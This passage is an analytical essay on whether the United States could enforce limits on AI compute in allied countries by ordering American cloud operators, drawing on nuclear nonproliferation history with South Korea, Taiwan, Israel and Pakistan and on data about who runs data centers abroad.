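# Why policing allied AI compute means policing American companies

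## What would it mean to police an ally's AI compute?

AI compute means the specialized chips and data centers that companies use to train and run AI models. People who want to govern AI often start with compute because it is physical. The most advanced models need thousands or tens of thousands of chips working together. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that hardware on this scale is a better point of control than the other inputs to AI because outsiders can detect it, count it and deny particular users access to it.

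If governments one day agree to limit how much AI each country may build, a cap on compute would be an obvious way to define the limit. No binding international cap exists today. If one did, and an American ally exceeded it, what could Washington do?

The nearest precedents are the nuclear weapons programs of South Korea, Taiwan and Israel. Each program belonged to a government, so American officials who wanted to stop it had to deal with that government. Allied compute here means AI compute in any US treaty ally or close partner, including the Gulf states, regardless of who owns it. Unlike those weapons programs, a data center in an allied country may run on American chips, under American management, for American customers. In that case, officials in Washington could send an order to an American company without going through the ally's foreign ministry, at least at first.

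Whether they could really do so depends on who does what at the data center.

### Who is who on one campus

A hypothetical 100-megawatt campus sits outside an allied capital. A local property company owns the land and buildings, and a local investment fund bought the chips, which came from an American designer. The operator is the company that runs the data center or sells its computing as a service, and it need not own the building or the chips. Here it is an American hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). The main tenant, the ally's leading AI company, rents most of the campus to train its models.

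Real projects can be at least this complicated. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) describes the UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi, which has a planned capacity of up to 5 gigawatts. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Another company, Khazna Data Centers, is constructing the buildings. One of its executives says in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that Khazna will hand capacity over to its customers this year. The rest of the campus is still only planned.

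In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu propose asking three questions about such cases, namely which country the compute is in, which country the data centers' owners come from, and which country the companies whose chips power them come from. The imaginary campus needs two more questions, because one further company may run the machines and another may train models on them.

### Which government has authority over whom

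International law recognizes several grounds on which a state may apply its law to people and their conduct. Two of them matter here.

Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens inside its borders, so the host government can make rules for everyone who does business on the campus. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) lists some of the host's powers: it can tax the operator, require it to work with local partners and make it keep certain data in the country.

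Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Fourth), an influential summary of American foreign relations law, recognizes a state's authority over the "conduct, interests, status, and relations" of its nationals outside its territory (the text is reprinted in H2O's casebook *Federal Criminal Law*).

Applied to the imaginary campus, the two principles give the following picture.

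| Party | Claim of the host government | Claim of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner (local) | Territory and nationality | No direct claim |
| Chip owner (local) | Territory and nationality | Only through export rules that follow the chips abroad |
| Operator (American) | Territory | Nationality |
| Tenant (local) | Territory and nationality | No direct claim, but Washington could order the operator to stop serving it |
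| Chip supplier (American) | Little, if it designs and sells from abroad | Territory and nationality |

Washington has authority over the company that rents machines to the ally's AI company, though not over the AI company as such. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) calls such operators "jurisdictional hooks", through which a government can claim authority over matters otherwise outside its reach.

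Washington also has leverage through the chip supplier, but it works more slowly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that data centers replace their chips and servers every three to six years, so a refusal to sell new chips might take years to shrink a campus that already has its hardware. An operator can cut off a tenant on machines that are already running, but Washington loses that faster route if a local operator replaces the American one.

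### From a legal claim to actual control

All this makes the operator look like a very convenient target. The law is less tidy than the table.

The hyperscaler might run the campus through a subsidiary incorporated in the host country. Whether the United States would treat that subsidiary as American depends on the test it applies. *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter in the American Society of International Law's guide for judges, explains that the United States sometimes assigns nationality by place of incorporation, sometimes by principal place of business and sometimes by both. The United States has also applied American rules to foreign subsidiaries because their parent companies are American. This caused little controversy when the rules were fiscal, but much more when they were embargoes and export controls. An order to cut back an ally's compute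 would resemble an embargo more than a tax rule.

The nationality principle lets a state make rules for its companies anywhere in the world, but enforcement, as ASIL explains, is primarily territorial. American officials may fine the parent company and go after its assets in the United States without anyone's permission, but they need the host government's consent to investigate at the campus. They would therefore have to put pressure on executives at home and rely on the company to carry out the order abroad.

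American law may not authorize an action that international law permits. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) describes how American courts increasingly presume that a federal statute covers only American territory unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. An official who wants to order a change at a foreign campus therefore needs a statute that applies abroad.

If Congress has passed such a statute, an ally that objects will find limited help in American courts. The previous Restatement, from 1987, treated reasonableness as a limit set by international law: a state must not apply its law abroad where doing so would be unreasonable given other states' interests. The current Restatement treats reasonableness only as a principle for interpreting American statutes. Under it, as Ryngaert points out, interference with another country's authority can be reasonable when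 it advances a legitimate American interest. Ryngaert agrees that state practice does not support the older rule, though he thinks more general principles, such as non-intervention, may still require some weighing of both sides' interests. The ally could make that argument in a diplomatic note, but it would be unwise to rely on it in an American court.

Two governments can each make a respectable claim on the same operator, and the two principles don't settle which government gets its way. Richardson and colleagues say that depends on enforcement power, existing international agreements and whether the company cooperates.

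### Keeping China out, and holding the ally to a limit

So far the order itself has been vague. Washington could have two quite different aims in policing allied compute, and people often confuse them.

One aim is to keep a third country, usually China, from using compute in an allied country. Existing American rules mostly serve this aim. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that these controls have constrained Chinese access to the best chips. But a Chinese company that cannot buy them might still rent them in an allied country and use them over a network, which is usually called remote access.

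The other aim is to stop the ally itself from exceeding an agreed limit. The ally could exceed it without any Chinese company's involvement if its own AI company trained a model domestically, perhaps with the government's approval, and used more compute than the ally had promised. The question of international limits concerns this second situation.

If a Chinese company tries to rent machines at the campus, the operator has to find out who the customer is and turn it away. The host government may not mind much. It loses some business, but no one is limiting how much AI its own citizens may build, and it may share the American worry about China. Washington and the host can plausibly want the same thing from the operator.

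If the concern is the ally's own excessive use of compute, checking identities doesn't help, because everyone already knows who the customer is. The operator has to measure what the customer does. Heim and colleagues describe techniques that they think cloud operators could probably use to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one for many users, and to estimate how much compute the work uses. But an operator can measure only the work that runs on its own machines. If the limit applies to the whole country, someone has to add up the figures from every operator there, including those that are not American.

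The politics change even more, because the host government is now the party that Washington wants to restrain, and it has territorial authority over the campus. If Washington orders the operator to shut down the machines, the host government can order the operator to keep them running.

American policy also does not currently treat a large allied data center as a problem. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build more compute together, and they see some of the same thinking in the Trump administration's Pax Silica initiative, which seeks a coalition to secure the AI supply chain. From that point of view, the imaginary campus is a success. Rules that keep Chinese customers out of it show some of what Washington can make an operator do, but they are much weaker evidence of whether Washington would, or could, make the operator turn away the ally.

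### Why American ownership might help, and why it might not

One hypothesis is that American companies make enforcement against allies easier. Washington has no legal authority to command an allied government, but it routinely commands American companies. Where an American company operates the data center, Washington can order the company to act instead of negotiating with the ally, and American courts can reach the company's executives and assets.

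A government policing AI compute would have few companies to watch. Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to banks, which governments already require to identify customers, keep records and block illicit payments, and they note that far fewer companies can supply compute for frontier AI than can run a bank. Richardson and colleagues roughly estimate, from 775 data center projects outside the United States, that American companies have 48 percent of the market abroad by investment value. Nuclear negotiators had to persuade governments to stop their own engineers, but the engineers in an ally's data centers may already work for an American company.

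The opposing hypothesis is that American companies make enforcement harder, because Washington would have to fight them as well as the ally. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put this year's spending on compute by the largest American technology companies at some $670 billion, or about 2 percent of US GDP. Companies of that size can hire lobbyists and take the government to court, and members of Congress have reason to listen to companies with data centers and employees in their states or districts.

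They would also have good reasons to refuse. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt data center with current Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, an order to idle half of the imaginary campus would cost nearly $100 million in revenue a month. The local fund that bought the chips would bear some of the loss and would no doubt raise it with its own government. The host country can also threaten the capital the operator has sunk there and its future business.

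Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer to governments that fear depending too heavily on foreign AI providers. A company that has sold an ally more control over its own computing will not want to be seen switching that computing off on Washington's instructions.

Neither hypothesis has much direct evidence. Heim and colleagues offer a proposal but say they have not explored its international legal side in detail. On the other side, Richardson and colleagues observe that control depends partly on company cooperation and that export controls can cost companies revenue. This gives some reason to expect resistance, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The point about Congress is an inference from how American politics generally works.

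Each hypothesis may also be right about a different stage. A company might lobby successfully against an order while officials are drafting it, then obey promptly once the order has legal force. Anyone who looked only at compliance would conclude that enforcement is easy, and would miss the orders that officials never issued. Because no binding limit on AI is in operation, the evidence on both stages has to come from related cases: export rules for chips, past disputes over American sanctions, and arms control, beginning with the allies that wanted nuclear weapons.

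## How did Washington restrain allies that sought nuclear weapons?

The United States has repeatedly tried to stop friendly governments from building nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programs under American pressure. Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons, and both received American aid for long periods. These cases show how much Washington could restrain an ally's program without an American company working inside it.

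A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Power reactors produce plutonium, but it stays in the spent fuel until someone separates it chemically, which is called reprocessing. Enrichment, the other route, raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A country with only power reactors still lacks bomb material, and most of the disputes below were about who would sell such a country the means to reprocess or enrich.

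### South Korea buys a French plant

In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea, which gave Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled the country, reason to doubt American protection. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, like other historians, treats that decision as a major cause of Park's secret weapons program, Project 890.

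*The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) reports that Park's officials first sought reprocessing technology in January 1972 from two American companies, Skelly Oil and Nuclear Fuel Services, and from Mitsubishi Oil of Japan. American opposition ended those efforts. In May the officials opened talks with the French atomic energy commission, and in April 1975 they signed a contract with a French company, Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles (SGN). So Washington easily kept American companies out of the deal, but at that stage it only led Park's officials to turn to a French supplier.

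Seoul described the plant as a place to study and train. American officials calculated that it could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. Burr reports that when Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll put this to the South Korean ambassador, the ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating".

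The United States put some of its pressure on South Korea through the supply of reactors and fuel. Westinghouse was supplying the country's first power reactor, Kori-1, and was due to supply a second, Kori-2. Both needed enriched uranium from the United States, and Washington interpreted its nuclear agreement with Seoul as giving it a veto over reprocessing of the spent fuel. Seoul accepted that interpretation in the summer of 1975. The veto did not cover spent fuel from the reactors South Korea was also buying from Canada, which ran on natural uranium. It was therefore important that Canada secured its own veto and made South Korea ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

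Kori-2 also needed money. The Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that finances foreign purchases of American goods, planned to provide $249 million in credits, which Congress could block. According to a 1975 State Department telegram, a congressman and a senator had already agreed to postpone hearings on the loan, and another senator was publicly attacking the French sale.

Ambassador Richard Sneider took these warnings to the South Korean government in August and September 1975. It refused to cancel the purchase, and refused again in October. Its officials offered to let Americans inspect the plant and asked why Washington was singling them out when Japan was buying a much larger reprocessing plant from the same country. Sneider replied that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified strip between the two Koreas. This was a fair strategic point, but the South Koreans understandably disliked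 it.

In November two senior State Department officials, Philip Habib and Winston Lord, asked Secretary of State Henry Kissinger for permission to press Seoul harder. In *Korean Reprocessing* (1975), they suspected "an element of bluff" in Seoul's position. They wanted to warn Park's government that it would lose the Kori-2 credits and might also lose future nuclear cooperation, and they wanted Canada to apply pressure at the same time.

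They also listed steps they were not proposing: breaking existing contracts, such as the one for Kori fuel, stopping all private American nuclear trade with South Korea, or threatening the security relationship. Washington could therefore have disrupted reactors that South Korea had already ordered from an American company, but the officials who most wanted to stop the French plant preferred to withhold new favors.

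The promise not to threaten the alliance was weak from the start. Habib and Lord themselves wanted to tell Seoul that cancellation was of key importance to "sustaining our overall bilateral relationship", a hint that a South Korean minister would almost certainly have understood. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011), which draws on a declassified 1978 CIA study, reports that American officials later told their counterparts in Park's government directly that the program endangered the alliance.

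Kissinger approved the tougher approach on December 2, 1975. Sneider warned the deputy prime minister of "very adverse implications", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's summary of a December 10 cable. That same week, SGN told a South Korean official that the project was late because the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, doubted that South Korea's aims were peaceful and was withholding his approval.

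Giscard had his own reasons to move slowly. According to Choi and Lee, he wanted American help with missiles and computers, but the Gaullists in his government wanted to keep exporting nuclear technology. He preferred that the customer cancel, and he asked President Ford to arrange this. French officials had already told the Americans that they would not object to a cancellation if someone reimbursed the company.

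According to an embassy cable, the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976), by January 14 the deputy prime minister was telling Sneider that his government had come a long way toward reversing its position and asking him not to rush it. Seoul cancelled the reprocessing plant later that month. The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) reports that South Korea assured Canada in writing that it was not pursuing the plant, and that the sale of a Canadian reactor went ahead the next day. Westinghouse later built Kori-2.

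Kissinger agreed with his Canadian counterpart that the allies had struck a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. This was premature, because Park did not suspend Project 890 until December 1976, and some research continued after President Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw more troops and the American nuclear weapons from South Korea. The matter was settled only in 1981, when the Reagan administration promised to maintain troop levels and Park's successor turned the research to civilian purposes.

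### Taiwan promises, and promises again

Taiwan's program was closer to the armed forces. It was first housed at the military's Chungshan Institute, according to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Nuclear History*. The later disputes centered on the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), which ran a research reactor supplied by Canada.

Taiwan also sought reprocessing technology from abroad. In January 1973 American diplomats urged its foreign minister not to buy a reprocessing plant. He denied that his government had approved one and did not mention that Taiwan had already signed a contract with a German company, according to declassified memoranda described in Taipei Times (1999). When the Americans confronted him, he promised that Taiwan would not take part in building such a plant.

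INER carried on with smaller facilities. In September 1976 Premier Chiang Ching-kuo pledged that Taiwan would not develop any reprocessing. The following year, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo’s Nuclear Ambitions* (2016), inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Taiwan had violated its safeguards by trying to use spent fuel outside the reactor site.

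The Carter administration then went beyond asking for another pledge and demanded that INER reorient its research toward producing power. Chiang accepted an American note to that effect in April 1977. Americans continued to visit, and in 1978 they found signs of a secret enrichment program. After another protest, Chiang declared that his government had "no intention whatsoever" of developing nuclear weapons, as quoted in the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*.

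Chiang gave way because Taiwan depended on the United States. It was building six power reactors, four designed by General Electric and two by Westinghouse, and relied on the United States to fuel them. Washington could threaten to end nuclear cooperation, and Taiwan had fewer other countries to turn to than South Korea did, since most governments no longer recognized it. Taiwan also needed American arms and, until the end of 1979, had a defense treaty with the United States to protect.

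None of this ended the work permanently. The last round began with Chang Hsien-yi, a colonel and senior INER official who allegedly informed for the CIA and fled Taiwan (in 1987 according to the National Security Archive, or in January 1988 by other accounts). The Reagan administration confronted Taipei over a new reprocessing effort, and Taiwan shut down the research reactor in 1988. American officials supplied the evidence and demanded the shutdown, but Taiwan's own staff had to carry it out.

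### Congress writes the threats into law

When the dispute with Seoul began, Congress had little leverage beyond its power over the loan. Over the next three years, it passed three measures that made punishment more automatic.

The Symington amendment of 1976 cuts off most economic and military aid to a country that buys or sells enrichment technology without accepting international safeguards on all its nuclear plants and material. The president can waive the cutoff only by certifying that it would seriously harm vital American interests and that he has reliable assurances the country will not acquire nuclear weapons.

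The Glenn amendment of 1977 imposes a similar penalty for trade in reprocessing technology, even when the plant would be under safeguards. It also applies to any country that explodes a nuclear device, except the five that the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, American companies may ship reactors and fuel to a country without nuclear weapons only if that country accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities and gives Washington a say over reprocessing. Exports must normally stop if the country explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement. The two amendments let Washington punish a foreign government by withholding American aid, while the 1978 act restricts American companies, which makes it the closest nuclear precedent for today's chip export rules.

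### Israel and Pakistan keep going

Israel began building its reactor at Dimona, with French help, before any of these laws existed. American experts visited the site during the 1960s, but restrictions limited what they could learn. In 1969 officials in the Nixon administration considered holding back Phantom fighter jets until Israel gave nuclear assurances, but Nixon decided against it. He met Prime Minister Golda Meir privately that September. According to historians' reconstruction from later documents, the two leaders reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce a weapon and the United States would stop pressing it to join the NPT.

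The visits to Dimona ended too. Six years later, Habib and Lord's staff treated this as a warning. They wrote that Israel had weakened the inspections with its own conditions, and that Washington gave them up rather than remain "associated with the use of that reactor".

Pakistan first tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The French government had let the Korean deal die, but it was much less willing to give up this one. The State Department's *France, 1973–1976* records Foreign Minister Jean Sauvagnargues complaining that Washington had had almost a year to raise the matter with Pakistan, and calling the American campaign against French nuclear exports "tendentious". France withdrew in 1978, but by then Pakistan was pursuing enrichment with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from a European consortium.

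Carter cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 under the Symington amendment. Pakistani officials insisted on their country's "unfettered right to do what it wishes", in the words of the National Security Archive's *Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), and continued the nuclear program. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. Congress passed a special waiver of the Symington penalty in 1981, and the Reagan administration offered Pakistan a $3.2 billion aid package over six years and also sold it F-16 fighters.

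In 1985 Congress tried to regain some control through the Pressler amendment, which allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents kept certifying through 1989, while the evidence against Pakistan grew. George H. W. Bush stopped certifying in October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, which suggests that the war had influenced the earlier certifications.

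*Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) argues from declassified documents and interviews that American officials tried to prevent Israel and Pakistan from getting the bomb and, when that failed, bargained for less, such as no tests and no public declarations. This is a useful correction to the common view that Washington simply tolerated both programs, since Israel has never openly tested a weapon and Pakistan did not do so until 1998. But both countries still got the bomb, so the policy failed at its main goal. The equivalent for a future cap on AI compute would be an ally that breaks the cap and agrees to keep quiet about it.

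### What made the pressure work?

Few historians doubt that American pressure mattered in Seoul and Taipei. They disagree about which kind mattered, and how much else was going on.

In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) studies West Germany, which gave up its nuclear ambitions in the 1960s. He argues that a protector can coerce an ally by threatening to abandon it, provided that the ally depends heavily on its military protection and expects to keep that protection if it complies. If this also explains South Korea's restraint, the reactor credits played only a minor role.

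Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, considers economic as well as military dependence on the United States. He argues that sanctions have worked by deterring dependent countries from starting nuclear programs since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible. Since then, sanctions have usually failed to stop programs already under way. But governments that go ahead despite the threat tend to have little to lose, so the record of imposed sanctions understates their effect. South Korea and Taiwan fit this argument because they started their programs before the threat was credible and backed down once it was.

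Hayes and Moon give more credit to reassurance. They say that Park backed down in 1976 primarily because the United States had shown its commitment to defend him, first with a more aggressive war plan and then with a large show of force in August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at the border. The show of force may help explain why Park suspended Project 890 in December, but it cannot explain why he cancelled the French contract, which he had done seven months before it. Hayes and Moon also report the CIA's observation that the project was performing badly and that Park had no immediate need for a bomb.

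Choi and Lee argue that France's change of position was decisive, because South Korea gave up once it saw that France would not honor the contract. In their account, Washington had to win France over, by helping with its missiles, in order to restrain South Korea. Yu (2016) also stresses the American talks with France.

We can't distinguish between these explanations using the record from December 1975, because Sneider's harsher warning and the bad news from SGN reached the South Koreans in the same week. But the threat to the reactor loan had failed on its own for four months, and Park's government held out for as long as it thought it had another supplier.

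These disagreements matter for AI compute. If allies comply mainly because they depend on the United States militarily, Washington might restrain a treaty ally no matter who owns the data centers, and American ownership adds little. If dependence on the supplier matters more, Washington's influence depends on whether the ally can replace the American company.

### Nobody American ran the plant

General Electric and Westinghouse sold these allies power reactors, which ran on American fuel. Washington could hold up an export license, a loan or a fuel shipment, much as it can now hold up a shipment of chips. But the allies' own utilities ran the power reactors, and no American company ran any of the allies' plants that could produce material for a bomb.

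| Country | Sensitive plant | Who controlled it | Source of the technology | Main American lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Planned reprocessing plant | State nuclear institute | France | Reactor credits and the alliance |
| Taiwan | Research reactor and reprocessing laboratories | Military-linked institute | Canada for the reactor | Nuclear cooperation and security ties |
| Israel | Dimona reactor and reprocessing plant | Government | France | Fighter jets, which Nixon did not withhold |
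| Pakistan | Enrichment plant at Kahuta | Government | Designs taken from a European consortium | Aid, which Carter cut and Reagan restored |

Washington once considered letting South Korea have its French plant on the condition that Americans had unimpeded access during construction and operation. Under this option, from the Habib and Lord memorandum, the United States could also have bought any plutonium the plant produced and returned it only as finished fuel rods, and South Korea would have accepted limits on how much it processed and kept.

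The State Department's science bureau thought this a defensible compromise, but the regional and political-military bureaus disagreed. They worried that American inspectors would end up vouching for a program that Washington distrusted, and that Seoul could later cancel the conditions and keep the plant. The staff paper suggested that American troops in South Korea might deter Seoul from doing so, but this meant the troops might have to stay indefinitely to restrain it.

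Those inspectors could only have reported that something was wrong, whereas an American operator can cut off its customer. The nuclear cases therefore probably understate what Washington could do quickly at an American-run data center. This is an inference, since nobody has tried cutting off a customer to enforce a limit on an ally.

Two of the bureaus' worries still apply to AI compute. A host government could take control of the site, leaving Washington to rely again on the kind of threats it used on Park. Stopping the machines also does not undo what they have already produced. Plutonium stays in the country after the inspectors leave, and a trained AI model may remain there as a copied file after the operator cuts off the customer.

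AI is also a harder case because Washington welcomes large data centers in allied countries. With South Korea, American officials could aim to prevent any plutonium plant at all. One of them told a visiting South Korean official in 1975 that the basic worry was a "plutonium facility physically present" in the country, however good the safeguards. With AI, Washington would have to allow the data centers and then police how much the ally does with them. Most of Kissinger's advisers rejected that kind of arrangement for plutonium plants.

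### Brazil finds another seller

When Washington restrains American companies, it can also lose the influence that comes with their business. Westinghouse had won the contract for Brazil's first power reactor and hoped for more orders. Brazil wanted the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing, but the United States would not let its companies sell those two sensitive technologies. In June 1975 Brazil signed a deal with West Germany for up to eight reactors and both technologies.

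Washington tried to prevent the sale but obtained only tighter safeguards. Lodal's White House staff memorandum, *VPWG Control of Non-Proliferation Process*, mentions the public controversy that followed. Officials considered this experience when they dealt with South Korea a few months later. Habib and Lord's staff wrote that strict American export rules had played a significant part in shutting American reactor makers out of Brazil, and that some people saw the policy as self-defeating because it lost both the sales and the leverage. They feared a repeat in Seoul, where French companies were already discussing two reactors that might displace American ones.

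In a December 1975 telegram, Kissinger's State Department told its embassy that the United States was not trying to keep French companies out of the South Korean market for reactors and other less sensitive goods. It did not want Paris to suspect that nonproliferation was a cover for promoting American sales. An ally may well have the same suspicion when American officials warn it against foreign cloud companies.

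The German deal turned out poorly for Brazil. The first German reactor did not start up until 2000, and Brazil never built the planned reprocessing plant. Still, Washington could not count on rival suppliers to fall short. South Korea had wanted a second supplier as much as Brazil did, but it depended on American troops, and France and Canada were willing to cooperate with Washington. Brazil did not depend on American troops, and West Germany wanted the sale.

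## How much allied compute do American companies own or run?

If American companies run most of the data centers in allied countries today, Washington has a target it lacked in the nuclear cases. The size of the American cloud companies makes this plausible, but a data center can count as American because of who operates it, who owns its chips or who designed them. The quality of the evidence varies widely among the three.

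### There isn't much allied compute yet

Most AI compute is in the United States, where Washington can regulate it without an ally's cooperation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, and that China had 14 percent that year. That left little more than a tenth for all other countries, allied or not. The European Union had less than 5 percent.

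Three close allies, Australia, Italy and South Korea, have no major publicly known concentrations of working AI chips, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon-Anthropic site in New Carlisle, Indiana.

This makes world totals a poor guide to allied compute, because they mostly reflect what American companies do at home. It also means that much of the allied compute a future agreement might limit is still only planned, and the companies that run today's data centers may not be the ones that run it.

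### 775 projects outside the United States

The best evidence on operators comes from Richardson and colleagues, who estimate that American companies have 48 percent of the market abroad. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", searched by hand where it found nothing clear, and reviewed the results themselves. By the time they stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 projects in 123 countries, some already running and others only planned.

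They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there, so the term covers companies with quite different powers over a customer. Their list of well-known American operators includes Equinix, which mostly rents space and power to companies that bring their own servers. Equinix could evict a tenant, but it would know much less than Amazon does about what the tenant's machines are doing.

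Few of the projects disclose how many chips they have, so Richardson and colleagues use investment value as a proxy for compute. This is fairly reasonable for AI data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that computing equipment accounts for the large majority of their capital cost and that its price is similar around the world. The proxy is weaker for the ordinary data centers in the sample, which may contain no AI chips.

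The shares, from the Richardson and colleagues appendices, are as follows.

| Operator | All projects | All value | AI projects | AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other local companies | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but theirs are much larger than average and make up 48 percent of the total value. Their share of value passes half only among the projects that public sources described as having AI applications, where it is 56 percent.

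The American share is uncertain mainly because the researchers found no operator for projects that make up over a third of the value (the bottom row). If none of those projects has an American operator, the American share of all value stays at 48 percent. If all of them do, it rises to 48 + 36 = 84 percent. If they split the same way as the projects with a known operator, it is 48 / (100 − 36), or 75 percent. The same three calculations for AI projects give 56, 81 and 75 percent.

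Richardson and colleagues mention the 75 percent figure and suggest that their headline number may understate the American role, partly because planned projects often have no announced operator. I think 75 percent is on the high side. Their starting list of well-known operators had ten American companies, twelve Chinese ones and four from everywhere else, none of them from South Korea, India, Taiwan, Japan or the Gulf. A regional telecom company's project is easier to miss in press reports than one run by Microsoft, so American companies are probably less common among the unidentified operators than among the identified ones.

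For AI projects, though, American operators account for most of the value even under the least favorable assumption. This is the strongest support in the data for the claim that American companies run most of the compute abroad.

"Abroad" here includes China, Russia and much of Africa as well as allied countries. Leaving out the projects that Chinese companies run inside China, which make up about 4 percent of all value, raises the American share only to 50 percent. The change is small partly because Chinese companies disclose so little about these projects.

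The appendices map investment by country but give no total for American allies or the Gulf. Richardson and colleagues do report that American operators were common throughout the Americas and Europe and in some Middle Eastern countries, while Chinese operators abroad were concentrated in Africa and South Asia. Saudi Arabia and Norway had both, with American operators accounting for more of the value. On this evidence, the American share among allies could well be higher than 48 percent. But the researchers also found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, and the first three are the sort of partners that matter here.

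Richardson and colleagues also estimate that Washington could claim authority over 76 percent of the world's compute capacity, a figure that is easy to misunderstand. They add the 54 percent located in the United States to 48 percent of the 46 percent located elsewhere. Most of the 76 percent is therefore on American soil, and the figure adds no information about allies beyond the 48 percent.

The data are also old for such a fast-moving industry. The projects total $360 billion of existing and planned investment, a little over half of what the largest American technology companies expect to spend this year. Some of the planned projects may never open. About a quarter of those in France, the Netherlands and Ireland had reported serious setbacks, such as delays or cancellations.

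### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It compares each chip's top speed on a common type of calculation with that of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and counts compute in H100 equivalents.

Google had about a quarter of the total, mostly in chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent.

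These numbers don't show who owns the chips in allied countries. Epoch AI takes the number of chips each designer sold and divides it among buyers, using company accounts and analysts' estimates. The results show who bought the chips, but not where the buyers installed them.

The world totals for where AI compute is located and who owns it don't establish how much allied compute American companies own. If about three-quarters of AI compute is in the United States, the hyperscalers could keep all their chips there and still own 71 percent of the world's supply. They could also own every AI chip in every allied country, since all the compute outside the United States and China comes to little more than a tenth of the total. The location and ownership figures come from different counts, so they won't fit together exactly, but the range of possible answers, from none to all of the allied compute,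 is far too wide for that to matter.

The hyperscalers' share in allied countries is probably below 71 percent. A Korean or French company that buys AI chips will usually install them at home, whereas American companies put most of theirs in the United States. A more precise estimate is hard to make because Epoch AI doesn't fully break down the owners outside the groups it tracks. Those other owners' share may also be growing, since Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its data center growth in the quarter ending January 2026.

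Even a perfect count of owners would miss some companies that Washington could order to act. Epoch would count the imaginary campus as local because a local fund bought its chips, while Richardson and colleagues would count it as American-operated. The second classification is more useful for cutting off a customer.

Figures for cloud services exports are an even less direct measure of how much allied compute American companies own or run. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87 percent of global cloud computing exports, and that high-income countries bought 84 percent of American exports in 2023. But these exports include services run on servers in the United States, such as a server in Virginia rented by a bank in Frankfurt, which are not allied compute.

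### Counting cloud regions

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, researchers connected with Oxford, examined where nine cloud providers with about 70 percent of the global market offer AI chips. The nine were Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, and the European companies Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. The researchers counted cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centers in one area.

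ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 regions, 132 of which had AI chips. Twenty-six of the 132 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. American companies ran 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*.

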